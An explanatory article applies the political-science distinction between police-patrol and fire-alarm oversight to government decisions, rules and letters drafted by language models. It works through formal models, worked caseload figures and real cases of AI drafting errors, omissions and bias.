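# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of AI-drafted decisions

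## What are police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight?

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways of supervising officials. In police-patrol oversight, a supervisor inspects some of the officials' work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, a supervisor sets up channels for complaints, such as appeals and public hearings, and acts when the people affected use them. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the terms in 1984 to describe how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. The distinction has a new use now that officials have begun to sign documents that a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) has largely written and that they cannot check in full.

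Suppose a housing office refuses a widow's application for help with her rent. A language model wrote the refusal from her file, and a caseworker with forty such letters to approve that day signed it. The letter counts a pension as income, but that pension stopped when her husband died. She may notice the mistake and appeal, which is fire-alarm oversight. Or an auditor may pull her file in a random sample of two hundred and compare the letter with her bank statements, which is police-patrol oversight.

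Suppose instead that the model overlooked a pension she does receive, so the office pays her too much. She has little reason to complain and may not know anything is wrong, though the auditor is as likely to pull the file as before. The first mistake is an adverse error, which harms the person the decision is about, and the second is a favourable error, which benefits them.

### The argument of 1984

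McCubbins and Schwartz were answering critics who thought Congress neglected its duty to supervise the agencies it had created. They replied that the critics had looked for police-patrol oversight and overlooked fire-alarm oversight.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes both definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative, to find and remedy violations of its goals and discourage new ones. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress "establishes a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" through which citizens and interest groups can examine decisions, accuse an agency of departing from those goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. "Sample" has a looser meaning here than in statistics, since the manual's example of a patrol is the yearly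 budget hearing, where members ask about whatever they choose. Such a hearing can uncover problems, but estimating how common they are requires selecting decisions at random.

The Congressional Research Service gives an example of fire-alarm oversight from 2014, when CNN and other outlets reported long waits for care at some veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed legislation. The example is not purely fire-alarm oversight, because the veterans department's inspector general, whose job is to inspect the department, also reported on the problem.

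The most obvious reason for legislators to prefer fire alarms is that they take less effort. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, a later restatement of the theory, McCubbins pointed out that leaders who wait for complaints spend little time looking for trouble, because people with a grievance do the looking. He argued that legislators also do not have to master the technical detail of a policy, because they need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests.

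Members of Congress can also claim political credit for fixing a problem that constituents brought to them, whereas a problem they find through police-patrol oversight may not bother any voters.

The remaining reason is that laws can be vague. A statute may require a "reasonable" fare or a "safe" product, and an inspector with only the statute to go on will struggle to tell whether an agency has strayed from it. As paraphrased in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of old student notes, ambiguous goals make violations hard to detect unless third parties complain. A complaint supplies the facts of a particular case, such as the fare a carrier charged a passenger. Congress can then decide whether it meant the law to allow that fare, much as a court works out a principle by deciding a case.

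Fire alarms suit legislators partly because they save resources and earn them credit. On this theory, Congress can miss an error without political harm if it troubles no organised group of voters. McCubbins wrote that members do not suffer politically when participation is lopsided, because diffuse groups that stay silent while their interests are at stake are unlikely to become an electoral force. This is a persuasive account of how politicians behave, but it doesn't establish how many wrong decisions go uncorrected, which is the figure one would want for a caseload of machine-written letters.

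US rulemaking has a built-in fire alarm. Under notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and answers the significant ones. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also requires agencies to connect their decisions to the evidence before them. McCubbins saw these requirements as tools of political control, because they let constituents learn what an agency is doing and ask members of Congress to step in before the decision is final. He considered the expense of taking part an advantage, because a group that bears it shows that it cares about the decision.

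### What models draft, and how the drafts go wrong

The documents at issue differ in who can read them. A rule is a regulation that an agency issues under powers from the legislature, and it binds everyone it covers. The agency gives its reasons, evidence and answers to comments in a preamble, which is published with the rule. An individual decision settles one person's case, such as a benefit claim or a visa application. A court order is a judge's binding instruction to the parties in a lawsuit. A memo advises an official what to decide, and the people it concerns may never see it.

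A language model writes all of these in the same way. Its developers train it on an enormous body of human writing until it can estimate which words are likely to come next in a text. When an official types an instruction, the model produces a likely continuation piece by piece, with some chance in the choice. This method almost guarantees fluent text. Ascher (2026) applied this point to agencies in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, concluding that how convincing a passage sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is. A model trained on thousands of sentences in which a regulator cites a study can write another that cites a nonexistent study, with a believable author, journal and year. Such invented citations, often called "hallucinated", look like real ones.

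Other faults are harder to notice. The model may omit an important fact, misread a statute, or lean towards the answer that the instruction hinted at, which researchers call sycophancy. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, granted that giving a model the relevant documents may improve its accuracy, and that beliefs about what models get wrong quickly become outdated. He doubted that anyone could yet say which faults would last.

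### The four steps of an alarm

A complaint can repair a faulty draft only if four things happen. First, an affected party (a person or organisation whose rights, money or duties the decision changes) or somebody acting for them must be able to see the error. Second, one of them must complain. Third, a responder (a body with the power to correct the decision, such as a court, agency, ombudsman or legislature) must take up the complaint. Fourth, the decision must change.

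The losses at each step multiply. Take some made-up figures: people can see 60% of the errors in a batch of decisions, they complain about half of the errors they see, the responder takes up half of the complaints, and it corrects 80% of the decisions it takes up. None of those numbers looks scandalous on its own. Yet the share of errors that the alarm corrects is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12%. The product of the first two numbers, 30%, is the complaint coverage: the share of all erroneous decisions about which somebody complains. (The sum leaves out lucky hits. The widow might appeal simply because she needs the money, and a reviewer might then find a mistake that she had never noticed.) A responder also has to deal with false alarms, complaints about decisions that contain no error, and the hours it spends on those are hours it cannot spend on the rest.

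A patrol can skip the first two steps because the inspector needs no complaint, but it still needs the last two. An auditor who finds the widow's pension but has no power over the housing office can only write a report.

One recent alarm, a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, led to a court ruling. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to help decide which grants to end, and cut roughly $100 million. In May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon blocked the National Endowment for the Humanities from carrying out the terminations, in a 143-page opinion that criticised how DOGE had used the chatbot. This was close to the best case for an alarm, because grantees could tell without an expert's help that they had lost their funding.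 The judge's grounds also went beyond any errors in the model's output. She held that the cuts were unconstitutional and that DOGE's officials had no authority to direct them. An affected party would find it much harder to notice and challenge an invented study cited on page 200 of a rule's preamble.

### AI drafting in government

The US Department of Transportation has gone furthest in announcing that it wants AI to write rules. In December 2025 it demonstrated Gemini, Google's language model, to more than 100 of its employees. ProPublica, which interviewed staff members and read meeting notes, reported the plan in January 2026. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini returned something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document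 that opens a notice-and-comment procedure. According to one staff member, the draft seemed to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

Three people who were there told ProPublica that the presenter showed little concern about invented material, because staff would catch it. He reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". That is an odd view of the section where an agency must justify itself and a reader would look for mistakes in its reasoning. At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough," according to the notes. He said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that a rule could go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

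By then the department had used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not published it. Some of the talk may have been salesmanship. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that his department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". In April Ascher still described the project as a reported plan.

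The other well-documented American case is SweetREX, a tool that DOGE built for deleting regulations and pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the instructions and slides through freedom-of-information requests. According to the reviewer guide in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), staff receive a spreadsheet that lists each section of a regulation with the tool's finding on whether a statute requires it. They mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", and the software then drafts the proposed rule. After the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument, staff select the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software emails them a draft within minutes.

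According to the slides, agency staff make all the decisions, but the form favors deletion. Deletion is "the default case", and a reviewer must write three or four sentences to justify keeping a provision that the tool has marked for deletion, but only one to justify deleting a provision that the tool would keep. A reviewer with several hundred rows to get through will notice the extra work.

So it matters whether the tool's findings are right, and some were not. *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a blog post by Lambert that reprints press coverage, includes the account of a HUD employee who found a couple of places where the tool flagged regulatory language as outside the statute. The employee said that the tool had misread the language and that the regulation was correct. This employee was acting as a police patrol. If the provisions had been removed, the next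 person to notice might have been a tenant who relied on one of them.

Nobody outside HUD can say whether the department has used SweetREX to repeal a rule. According to Skerry's *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, a critical commentary for the campaign group Public Citizen, officials discussed the tool on a White House budget office call in August 2025, when it was still in development. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop, for *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, that neither the records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would show whether HUD had used it for a repeal. HUD does not list the tool in its public inventory of AI uses and did not answer FedScoop's questions. In July 2026 Lauren Harper, who covers government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, accused the department of inventing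 a privilege to withhold records about its use of AI. This secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing which rules deserve a second look, but fire-alarm oversight can still partly work, because a tenant can object to a misread statute without knowing whether AI was involved.

An AI draft has already become law outside the United States. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and it took effect that November. The Associated Press reported that Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written the text. When his colleagues voted, they did not know there was anything unusual to check.

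### Why signers lean on later checks

DOGE's slides estimated that the legal work on one section of a regulation takes 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. Analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments takes up 10 hours of the first estimate and 12 minutes of the second. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumptions about human review were "wildly incorrect", since review often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted out fairly quickly. Even if output did rise fifteenfold as promised, the signer would read no faster and might have fewer colleagues to share the work. ProPublica noted that the Transportation Department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys.

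Verifying a draft's claims also takes more work than reading them. A lawyer can check the model's description of one case by looking it up, but to confirm that a rule agrees with all the relevant precedents, the lawyer would have to redo the research, and the draft would save very little work. Ascher concluded that agencies should not use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work, and that they should generate no more than staff can properly review. He also worried about automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine whose prose sounds authoritative, which can lead even reviewers with enough time to approve drafts without properly checking them.

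An official who will not slow down the drafting has to sign text that nobody has fully checked and rely on later readers to object. For a rule, those readers are the White House office that reviews drafts, then the public during the comment period, then perhaps a judge. "Good enough" is a tolerable standard for a first draft if they are attentive. But in the SweetREX procedure, the software that drafts the rule also groups and summarises the objections to it. A commenter who spotted a misread statute would rely on that software to pass the point on to an agency lawyer.

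## When does relying on complaints work?

People may complain about a decision because they dislike it, even if it is correct, so a legislator who waits for complaints needs a reason to believe them. Since 1984, political scientists and economists have built mathematical models of when such a reason exists and what happens when people keep quiet.

### Why believe a complaint?

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modelled a legislature that must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing what the proposal would do. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone prefers the outcome nearest their own favourite point. An informed party, such as an interest group, tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than the current policy. The informant may be lying, but with probability v an independent source then reveals the truth,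 and an informant caught lying incurs a penalty t. Before deciding, the legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation, which is a form of police-patrol oversight.

The informant weighs the expected penalty, t × v, against what a successful lie would gain. Suppose the penalty is worth 0.5 on the policy scale and the chance of exposure is one in ten, so the expected penalty is 0.05. Replacing a policy with one 0.04 away cannot gain anyone more than 0.04, so nobody will lie about a change that small. A legislature told that a proposal is "better" than the current policy can therefore rule out that it is slightly worse, but not that it is much worse. A lie about a much worse proposal might gain the informant more than the expected penalty, so informants with the most at stake remain the hardest to trust.

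People's willingness to spend money or effort on an action also shows how much they have at stake. In the model, writing a rule and taking comments on it use up an agency's staff time and money, so an agency that goes ahead must want a change big enough to justify the expense. The same reasoning applies to complainants. As Lupia and McCubbins noted, anyone who challenges a regulation in a US federal court must generally show actual damage to their own interests, a requirement called standing, though Congress has loosened it in some environmental laws. But a complainant's stake doesn't show whether the complaint is justified. A company that stands to lose millions under a lawful rule has good reason to sue, while a widow refused help with her rent may have an excellent case and no money for a lawyer.

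A supervisor can more easily trust informants who want what it wants, since they have little reason to mislead it. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, Bawn (1994) objected that such informants are rare. Legislators answer to mixed constituencies and bargain with one another, so what Congress and the agency want usually falls between what the groups that gain from a regulation want and what the groups that pay for it want. On air quality, for example, Congress hears from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and from the National Coal Association. It can't simply take either group's word, but it knows what each wants, often better than it knows the effects of its current policy, and can discount their claims accordingly.

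Opponents can also check each other. If a lobbyist expects a rival to expose a lie, honesty is safer, especially for a group that wants legislators to keep taking its calls. Lupia and McCubbins expected this to work best on issues that matter to many informed interests. A clean-air rule is such an issue, but a refusal of rent support isn't, because no rival group will examine one widow's account of her pension. She needs a document to confirm it instead, such as a bank statement.

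The model does not require any one of these supports for a complaint, except in a few extreme cases. But if all of them are missing, the legislature learns nothing from complaints. If it also lacks the resources to inspect the work itself, it has in effect handed its power to the agency.

### The errors nobody reports

Unlike the informant in Lupia and McCubbins's model, who always says something, a benefit claimant can stay silent, and has good reason to when a mistake is in her favour. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) analyses how this silence affects officials.

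In his model, an official gathers evidence that points the right way with probability q, then decides whether to grant a benefit. The claimant knows whether she qualifies but wants the benefit regardless, so she complains if the official wrongly refuses it but not if the official wrongly grants it. The official suffers only when a supervisor investigates and finds a mistake.

Now suppose the evidence tells the official to refuse. If she does, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a complaint will follow. If she ignores the evidence and approves the claim, she is wrong with the higher probability q, but only a check on approvals that nobody complained about would catch her. She will refuse honestly only if

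(1 − q) × R ≤ q × A,

where R is the chance that the supervisor investigates a complaint about a refusal, and A is the chance that the supervisor checks an approval. Take an official whose evidence is right 90% of the time and a supervisor who investigates every complaint. The supervisor must also check at least 11% of approvals, or the official will do better by giving in. If her evidence is right only 60% of the time, the figure rises to 67%. A supervisor who relies on complaints alone checks no approvals, so an official who fears complaints has no reason to refuse anyone.

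To counter the pull towards leniency, Prendergast proposes that the supervisor leave some valid complaints uninvestigated, which makes refusing less dangerous for the official, and check more approvals than their errors alone would justify. In his numerical example, the cost of investigating rises with the square of how often the supervisor does it. If there were no pull towards leniency, the best policy for the 60% official would be to investigate every complaint and 40% of approvals. With that pull, his formulas give 79% of complaints and 53% of approvals. The distortion almost disappears for the 90% official. In general, the pull makes the supervisor investigate more cases but correct fewer mistakes.

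There is some evidence that officials do behave this way. Prendergast cited press reports that US tax investigations fell sharply after Congress stepped up its scrutiny of the tax service and auditors began to fear for their jobs. The economist Clare Leaver studied the state commissions that regulate utility prices. She theorized that commissioners worried about their reputations avoid reviews that would provoke loud complaints. Shorter terms should make commissioners more anxious, and the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* reports that the share of utilities facing a formal review fell in states that shortened terms during the 1980s. Neither case is a clean test, since a legislature that reins in its tax inspectors may just want fewer inspections.

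The prediction also depends on wrongly refused people complaining. If only 8% of them do, refusing is about a twelfth as risky for the official as it would be if they all did, and checking 1% of approvals is enough to keep the 90% official honest. An office under pressure to save money may then lean towards refusal. Complaints push officials away from whichever error is more likely to get them into trouble, so they don't always make officials more lenient.

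### False alarms and biased complainants

Prendergast deliberately left false alarms out of his model. He assumed that an investigation always uncovers the truth and that complaining is a small burden, so a claimant with no case gains nothing by complaining. Real investigators make mistakes, so an appeal without merit sometimes succeeds. He also recognised that if the burden is very small compared with the benefit, everyone who is refused will complain, and a complaint will no longer indicate an error.

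Too many alarms can also lead a responder to ignore them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes a model of this by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, set in the US federal courts. Three judges decide an appeal, and a dissent by one of them can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have departed from its doctrine. But if the dissenter's views are extreme, she will also dissent over small departures that the Court would rather let pass. The Court learns to ignore her, so her dissents no longer deter her colleagues from departing from its doctrine.

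Cameron and Gordon's model is about voters judging a politician, but its logic applies to any supervisor who hears from partisans. They compared bare assertion, which game theorists call cheap talk, with hard evidence that the listener can easily check. A rival who wants the official to look bad would make the same accusation whatever the facts, so the listener learns nothing from his bare assertion. The listener does learn something from his hard evidence, although he will hide any proof that the official was right. If the official can publish that proof herself, the listener gets all the available evidence, as a jury does when prosecution and defence each present their side.

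Even truthful alarms can do harm, because an official who fears exposure may choose the option whose failures are hardest to prove. Suppose her judgement favours an action that, if mistaken, is three times as likely as the alternative to leave proof of the mistake. An official who is right 60% of the time does better to go against her own judgement. One who is right 80% of the time should follow it, because for her the switch would pay only if proof were more than four times as likely. (The threshold is q/(1 − q), which also comes out of Prendergast's inequality.)

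Publishing good results does not fully solve this problem when the complainant is an activist who always wants the same policy. A landlords' association that wants the housing office to pay more rent support has no reason to expose overpayments, and neither does the official who approved them.

### Does Congress really wait for alarms?

McCubbins and Schwartz also claimed that legislators in practice prefer alarms to patrols. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering tested this in 2013 by counting congressional hearings and found evidence against a strong preference for alarms. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (2016), MacDonald and McGrath list Balla and Deering's article among the evidence that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies.

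MacDonald and McGrath's own data on hearings from 1946 to 2010 support the same conclusion. Committees hold many oversight hearings when Congress and the president belong to different parties, as one would expect, but they hold just as many in the first session after one party takes control of both. The researchers think the new majority uses friendly appointees to undo what agencies did under the previous president. If so, elections determine when those hearings happen, and they can happen without any complaints.

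Beermann (2006), in *Congressional Administration*, made a broader version of the objection. He argued that Congress does a great deal of oversight that does not respond to any particular alarm, which contradicts the model's prediction. His survey covers conditions attached to spending laws, Senate votes on appointments, direct contact with agencies, and casework, in which a member's office helps a constituent who is having trouble with an agency. Casework usually begins with a complaint, so not all of this activity counts against the model.

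Defenders of the 1984 article can best reply that hearings are a poor measure of police-patrol oversight. For *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald (2023) read the chair's opening statements from 365 randomly sampled hearings of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, held from 1969 to 2018. None of the hearings was about a bill, and researchers usually count such hearings as oversight. In 45% of them, the chair did not mention any agency's conduct. One, for example, was about the rising price of car insurance, which no federal agency regulated. Only 46% were mainly about what an agency had done. MacDonald also found that real scrutiny of agencies began to decline in the mid to late 1980s and dropped again in 1995, a trend that did not show up in simple counts of hearings.

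This weakens the case against McCubbins and Schwartz but does not prove them right. MacDonald studied one committee and did not sort the genuine oversight hearings by whether a complaint had prompted them. A member may also raise a constituent's grievance at a scheduled budget hearing, which makes the hearing part police patrol and part fire alarm.

Congress also responds to some alarms and not others. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, matched 13 million public comments on proposed rules to the places they came from. Members were more likely to criticise an agency publicly, contact it privately or summon its officials when large numbers of people or groups from their own districts opposed a rule. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, surveyed lobbyists involved in an air-quality rule and argued that interest groups keep working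 after they sound the alarm, by helping sympathetic legislators to intervene. The average member had only a 5% chance of sending the Environmental Protection Agency a substantive letter about any one rule, according to Brookings' *Member comments*. Someone who receives a wrong benefit letter has no large group or lobbyist supporting her, so she is better off with an appeals body that has to hear her case.

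### A caseload of 10,000 decisions

An invented caseload shows what these conditions add up to. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Half of the errors, 250, are adverse. The people affected notice 40% of those, or 100. They complain about 20% of the errors they notice, which makes 20 complaints, and half of the complaints succeed. The office therefore corrects 10 of its 500 errors:

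0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%.

People complained about 20 of the 500 errors, so complaint coverage is 4%. An auditor who read 200 randomly chosen files and missed nothing could expect to find ten errors, about five of them favourable.

Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of corrections. The lowest rate has the most room to rise.

| Change to the invented caseload | Errors corrected | Share of all 500 errors |
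|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 10 | 2% |
| Every complaint succeeds | 20 | 4% |
| People notice every adverse error | 25 | 5% |
| People complain about every adverse error they notice | 50 | 10% |
| All three changes together | 250 | 50% |

With these figures, getting people to complain matters most. Reforming the appeals body helps least, because only 20 cases get there. Even a perfect complaint system would leave the 250 favourable errors uncorrected.

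Fire-alarm oversight may also prevent errors, because officials who expect complaints will take more care. How much more depends on how often complaints against their decisions succeed. Here a successful complaint follows one decision in a thousand. Suppose a caseworker could prevent all of these reversals by spending an extra ten minutes on every letter. She would spend 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, for each reversal she avoided. Fear of complaints would give her a reason to do this only if a reversal were worse for her than a month's extra work.

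### What AI drafting changes

AI drafting makes decisions quicker to produce, so complaints can outgrow the time available to hear them. In the invented caseload, suppose that 1% of the people whose decisions were correct, or 95 people, also complain, and that the appeals body has time for exactly 115 complaints. It can then hear all 95 of these complaints and the 20 valid ones. If the office issues 100,000 letters with the same error rate and the same appeals staff, complaints rise to 1,150, but the appeals body can still hear only 115. If it picks them at random, it again finds about 20 valid ones and corrects about 10 errors, but now out of 5,000 instead of 500. The higher volume alone cuts the share of errors corrected from 2% to 0.2%.

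Fast drafting also weakens a clue that Lupia and McCubbins thought legislators could use. When a rule took months of staff time, proposing it suggested that the agency wanted a substantial change. The Transportation Department's general counsel hoped Gemini could draft a rule in 20 minutes, and proposing a rule written that quickly would be much weaker evidence of what the agency wanted.

Readers have less reason to doubt a clear, confident letter than a muddled one, even if both rest on the same mistake about a pension, so fluency affects how many errors they notice. If fluent drafting cut the share of adverse errors that people notice from 40% to 20%, the original office would correct 5 errors instead of 10. Fluency also affects the caseworker who signs the letter. In Prendergast's terms, she has a lower q if she skims a persuasive draft, and the lower q is, the more approvals a supervisor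 must check to keep her from giving in to claimants.

Language models also make complaining easier, because they can write a claimant's appeal. Complaining is the step with the most room to improve, so this could do a lot of good. If people complained about 60% of the adverse errors they noticed instead of 20%, the original 10,000 decisions would produce 60 valid complaints, and an appeals body with enough staff would correct 30 errors. But people with no case can use the same software. Suppose the share of correct decisions that draw a complaint rises from 1% to 10%, producing 950 invalid complaints. Only 6% of all complaints would then be valid. If the appeals body still had time for only 115 complaints, chosen at random, it would hear about seven valid ones and correct three or four errors, fewer than the 10 it would correct at the original complaint rates.

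Cameron and Gordon's distinction between assertion and hard evidence suggests that the appeals body would do better to start with appeals that include something a clerk can check in a minute than to choose at random. A model can write a moving letter for anyone, but a widow whose husband's pension has stopped can also send a bank statement that shows it.

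## Which errors in AI drafts can affected people see?

The widow knows to send a bank statement because her refusal letter lists the pension. If the letter had given only her total income, she would have had no specific figure to dispute. If the model had misread the housing regulations instead of her file, a bank statement would not have shown the error.

Three questions help predict how likely an affected person is to complain about an error. Can a reader find the error from the text alone, as when a sum doesn't add up? If not, does the affected person know what is needed to find it, such as her own income or the current law? And does the error give her a reason to object?

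### One letter with six errors

Suppose the same office cuts the rent support of a tenant who works part-time and cares for her disabled brother. The letter, which a language model drafted, justifies its method with a study of household budgets that does not exist. It also cites a real survey of local rents, but gives the figure for one-bedroom flats as the figure for two-bedroom flats. It states that she works 30 hours a week when she works 20. It applies a savings limit of $5,000, which the city raised to $8,000 last year. It leaves out an exception that spares carers one of the deductions. It overlooks the rent she receives from a lodger, a mistake that leaves her $50 a month better off.

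| Error | Can she check it from the text alone? | Does she have the knowledge? | Does she have a reason to object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study | Almost: there is a title to search for | Only if she can search the right catalogues | Yes, if it affects her award |
| Misdescribed rent survey | No | Only if she finds and reads the survey | Yes |
| Wrong working hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repealed savings limit | No | Only if she knows the current limit | Yes |
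| Omitted exception for carers | No | Only if she already knows about it | Yes |
| Overlooked lodger | No | Yes | No, unless she fears having to repay the money |

Of these errors, the wrong working hours are the most likely to produce a successful complaint, because she can prove the mistake with her payslips. Something similar happened in February 2026, when Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a biomedical researcher at McMaster University. The lawyer Powell (2026) writes in *When AI gets it wrong* that the refusal letter listed Adé's duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The letter included a disclaimer that generative AI had been used and that an officer had verified its output. Adé's own lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides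 your visa*, the department later said that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, which seems to contradict the disclaimer.

Adé could see the mistake without knowing anything about AI or immigration law, and the mistake was absurd. If the letter had described her as a laboratory technician, she would still have noticed, but a busy reviewer might have thought she was just arguing about her job title.

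Anyone can search for a cited study, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it was invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked AI models to check material that included 132 genuine court citations that could not be looked up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of those citations as invented. A tenant who relies on free searches could make the same mistake, and commercial legal databases may charge up to $100 for a query. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with rulings from all of its courts, and a tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". How easily an affected person can expose an invented citation can therefore depend partly on which country they live in.

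Exposing the study may not help the tenant, because the office can delete the reference and leave her award as it was. The savings limit matters much more to her, but it is harder to question because $5,000 was correct until last year and still appears in many old leaflets and web pages.

### Omissions

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, divided the errors in AI legal drafts into errors of commission, which state something false, and errors of omission, which leave out something that matters. A reader can check a false statement against the record, but Williams argued that finding an omission requires redoing the work the model was supposed to save. In the tenant's case, the reader would have to search the housing regulations for every exception that might apply to a carer. This is slightly overstated, since a welfare adviser who knows the exception by heart would notice at once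 that it was missing, though only because she has already done the work on other people's cases.

Rules can have the same fault. Jones and Ünel warned in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that an agency that defers to a model may adopt a rule that looks reasonable at a glance but ignores an important factor. A trade association with its own engineers may notice the omission, but an affected household probably won't.

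Asking another AI system to check the text doesn't help much with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of having a model judge clean clinical notes and damaged copies of them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the damage was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in models repairing faulty answer keys for a word-classification task. Two older open models caught 71% and 86% of the planted wrong entries, but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, though it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct.

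Software can find omissions if it can read the source document. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. Their program learns from doctors' old summaries which sentences in a patient's notes doctors tend to include. It then lists the important-looking sentences that a new AI summary has left out, in under 20 seconds and for 13 cents at most. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the source and measure how much less probable the finished summary becomes. The probability should fall if the summary covers that fact and barely change if it omits it. An inspector with the case file could use either method, but the tenant, who has only the letter, could not.

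In 2024 the UK's Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists read every summary before officials used it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

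The Home Office also reviewed a sample of the decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the review doesn't show that quality would be similar without that check. Officials saved an average of 23 minutes per case on reviewing transcripts, and an office would lose some of that saving if specialists checked every summary first.

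An asylum seeker is well placed to spot a missing passage because she knows what she said in the interview. But SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that applicants are not told when officials use AI tools in their cases. A refusal letter can also give the official's conclusions without identifying the parts of her account that the official never read.

### Slant and small biases

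A summary can also mislead without stating anything false or leaving out a whole topic. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with the care records of 617 older people from one London borough. He used a language model to make a copy of each record in which only the person's gender differed. He then had four models summarise both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries.

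Given the two versions, Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health, described their conditions more directly, and more often played down women's needs. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives an example in which the summary for an 84-year-old man mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes for a woman suggested she was "independent" despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures.

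The woman in that example might well agree that she is independent. To see the slant, she would have to compare her summary with the man's, which exists only because Rickman created him. Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), but a woman can't learn from that figure whether her own council uses Gemma. Rickman measured wording, not the care people received, so the effect on services remains unknown.

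Pooled records can reveal a bias like this because chance differences shrink as the number of records grows. Suppose a model mentions mobility problems in 60% of men's summaries and 50% of women's, although their needs are the same. With n summaries of each kind, the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n.

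With 100 summaries each for men and women, the standard error of the gap between them is 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 each, it is 1.4 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In a real caseload, men and women may also have different needs, which could justify some of the gap. Rickman avoids this problem by swapping the gender in each record, but only someone with both the records and the model can run that test.

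Canadian visa applicants have tried to pool data themselves. The immigration department sorts applications with automated tools, which it describes as mainly rules-based, before an officer opens them. New Canadian Media reported that University of Toronto researchers studied thousands of Reddit posts in which applicants compared their results to try to work out how much money they needed in the bank and whether they had to own property. People who post on Reddit are not a random sample, and they cannot see other applicants' files. Official totals are more informative because they can show patterns that no applicant could find in her own refusal. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why the approval rate for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor.

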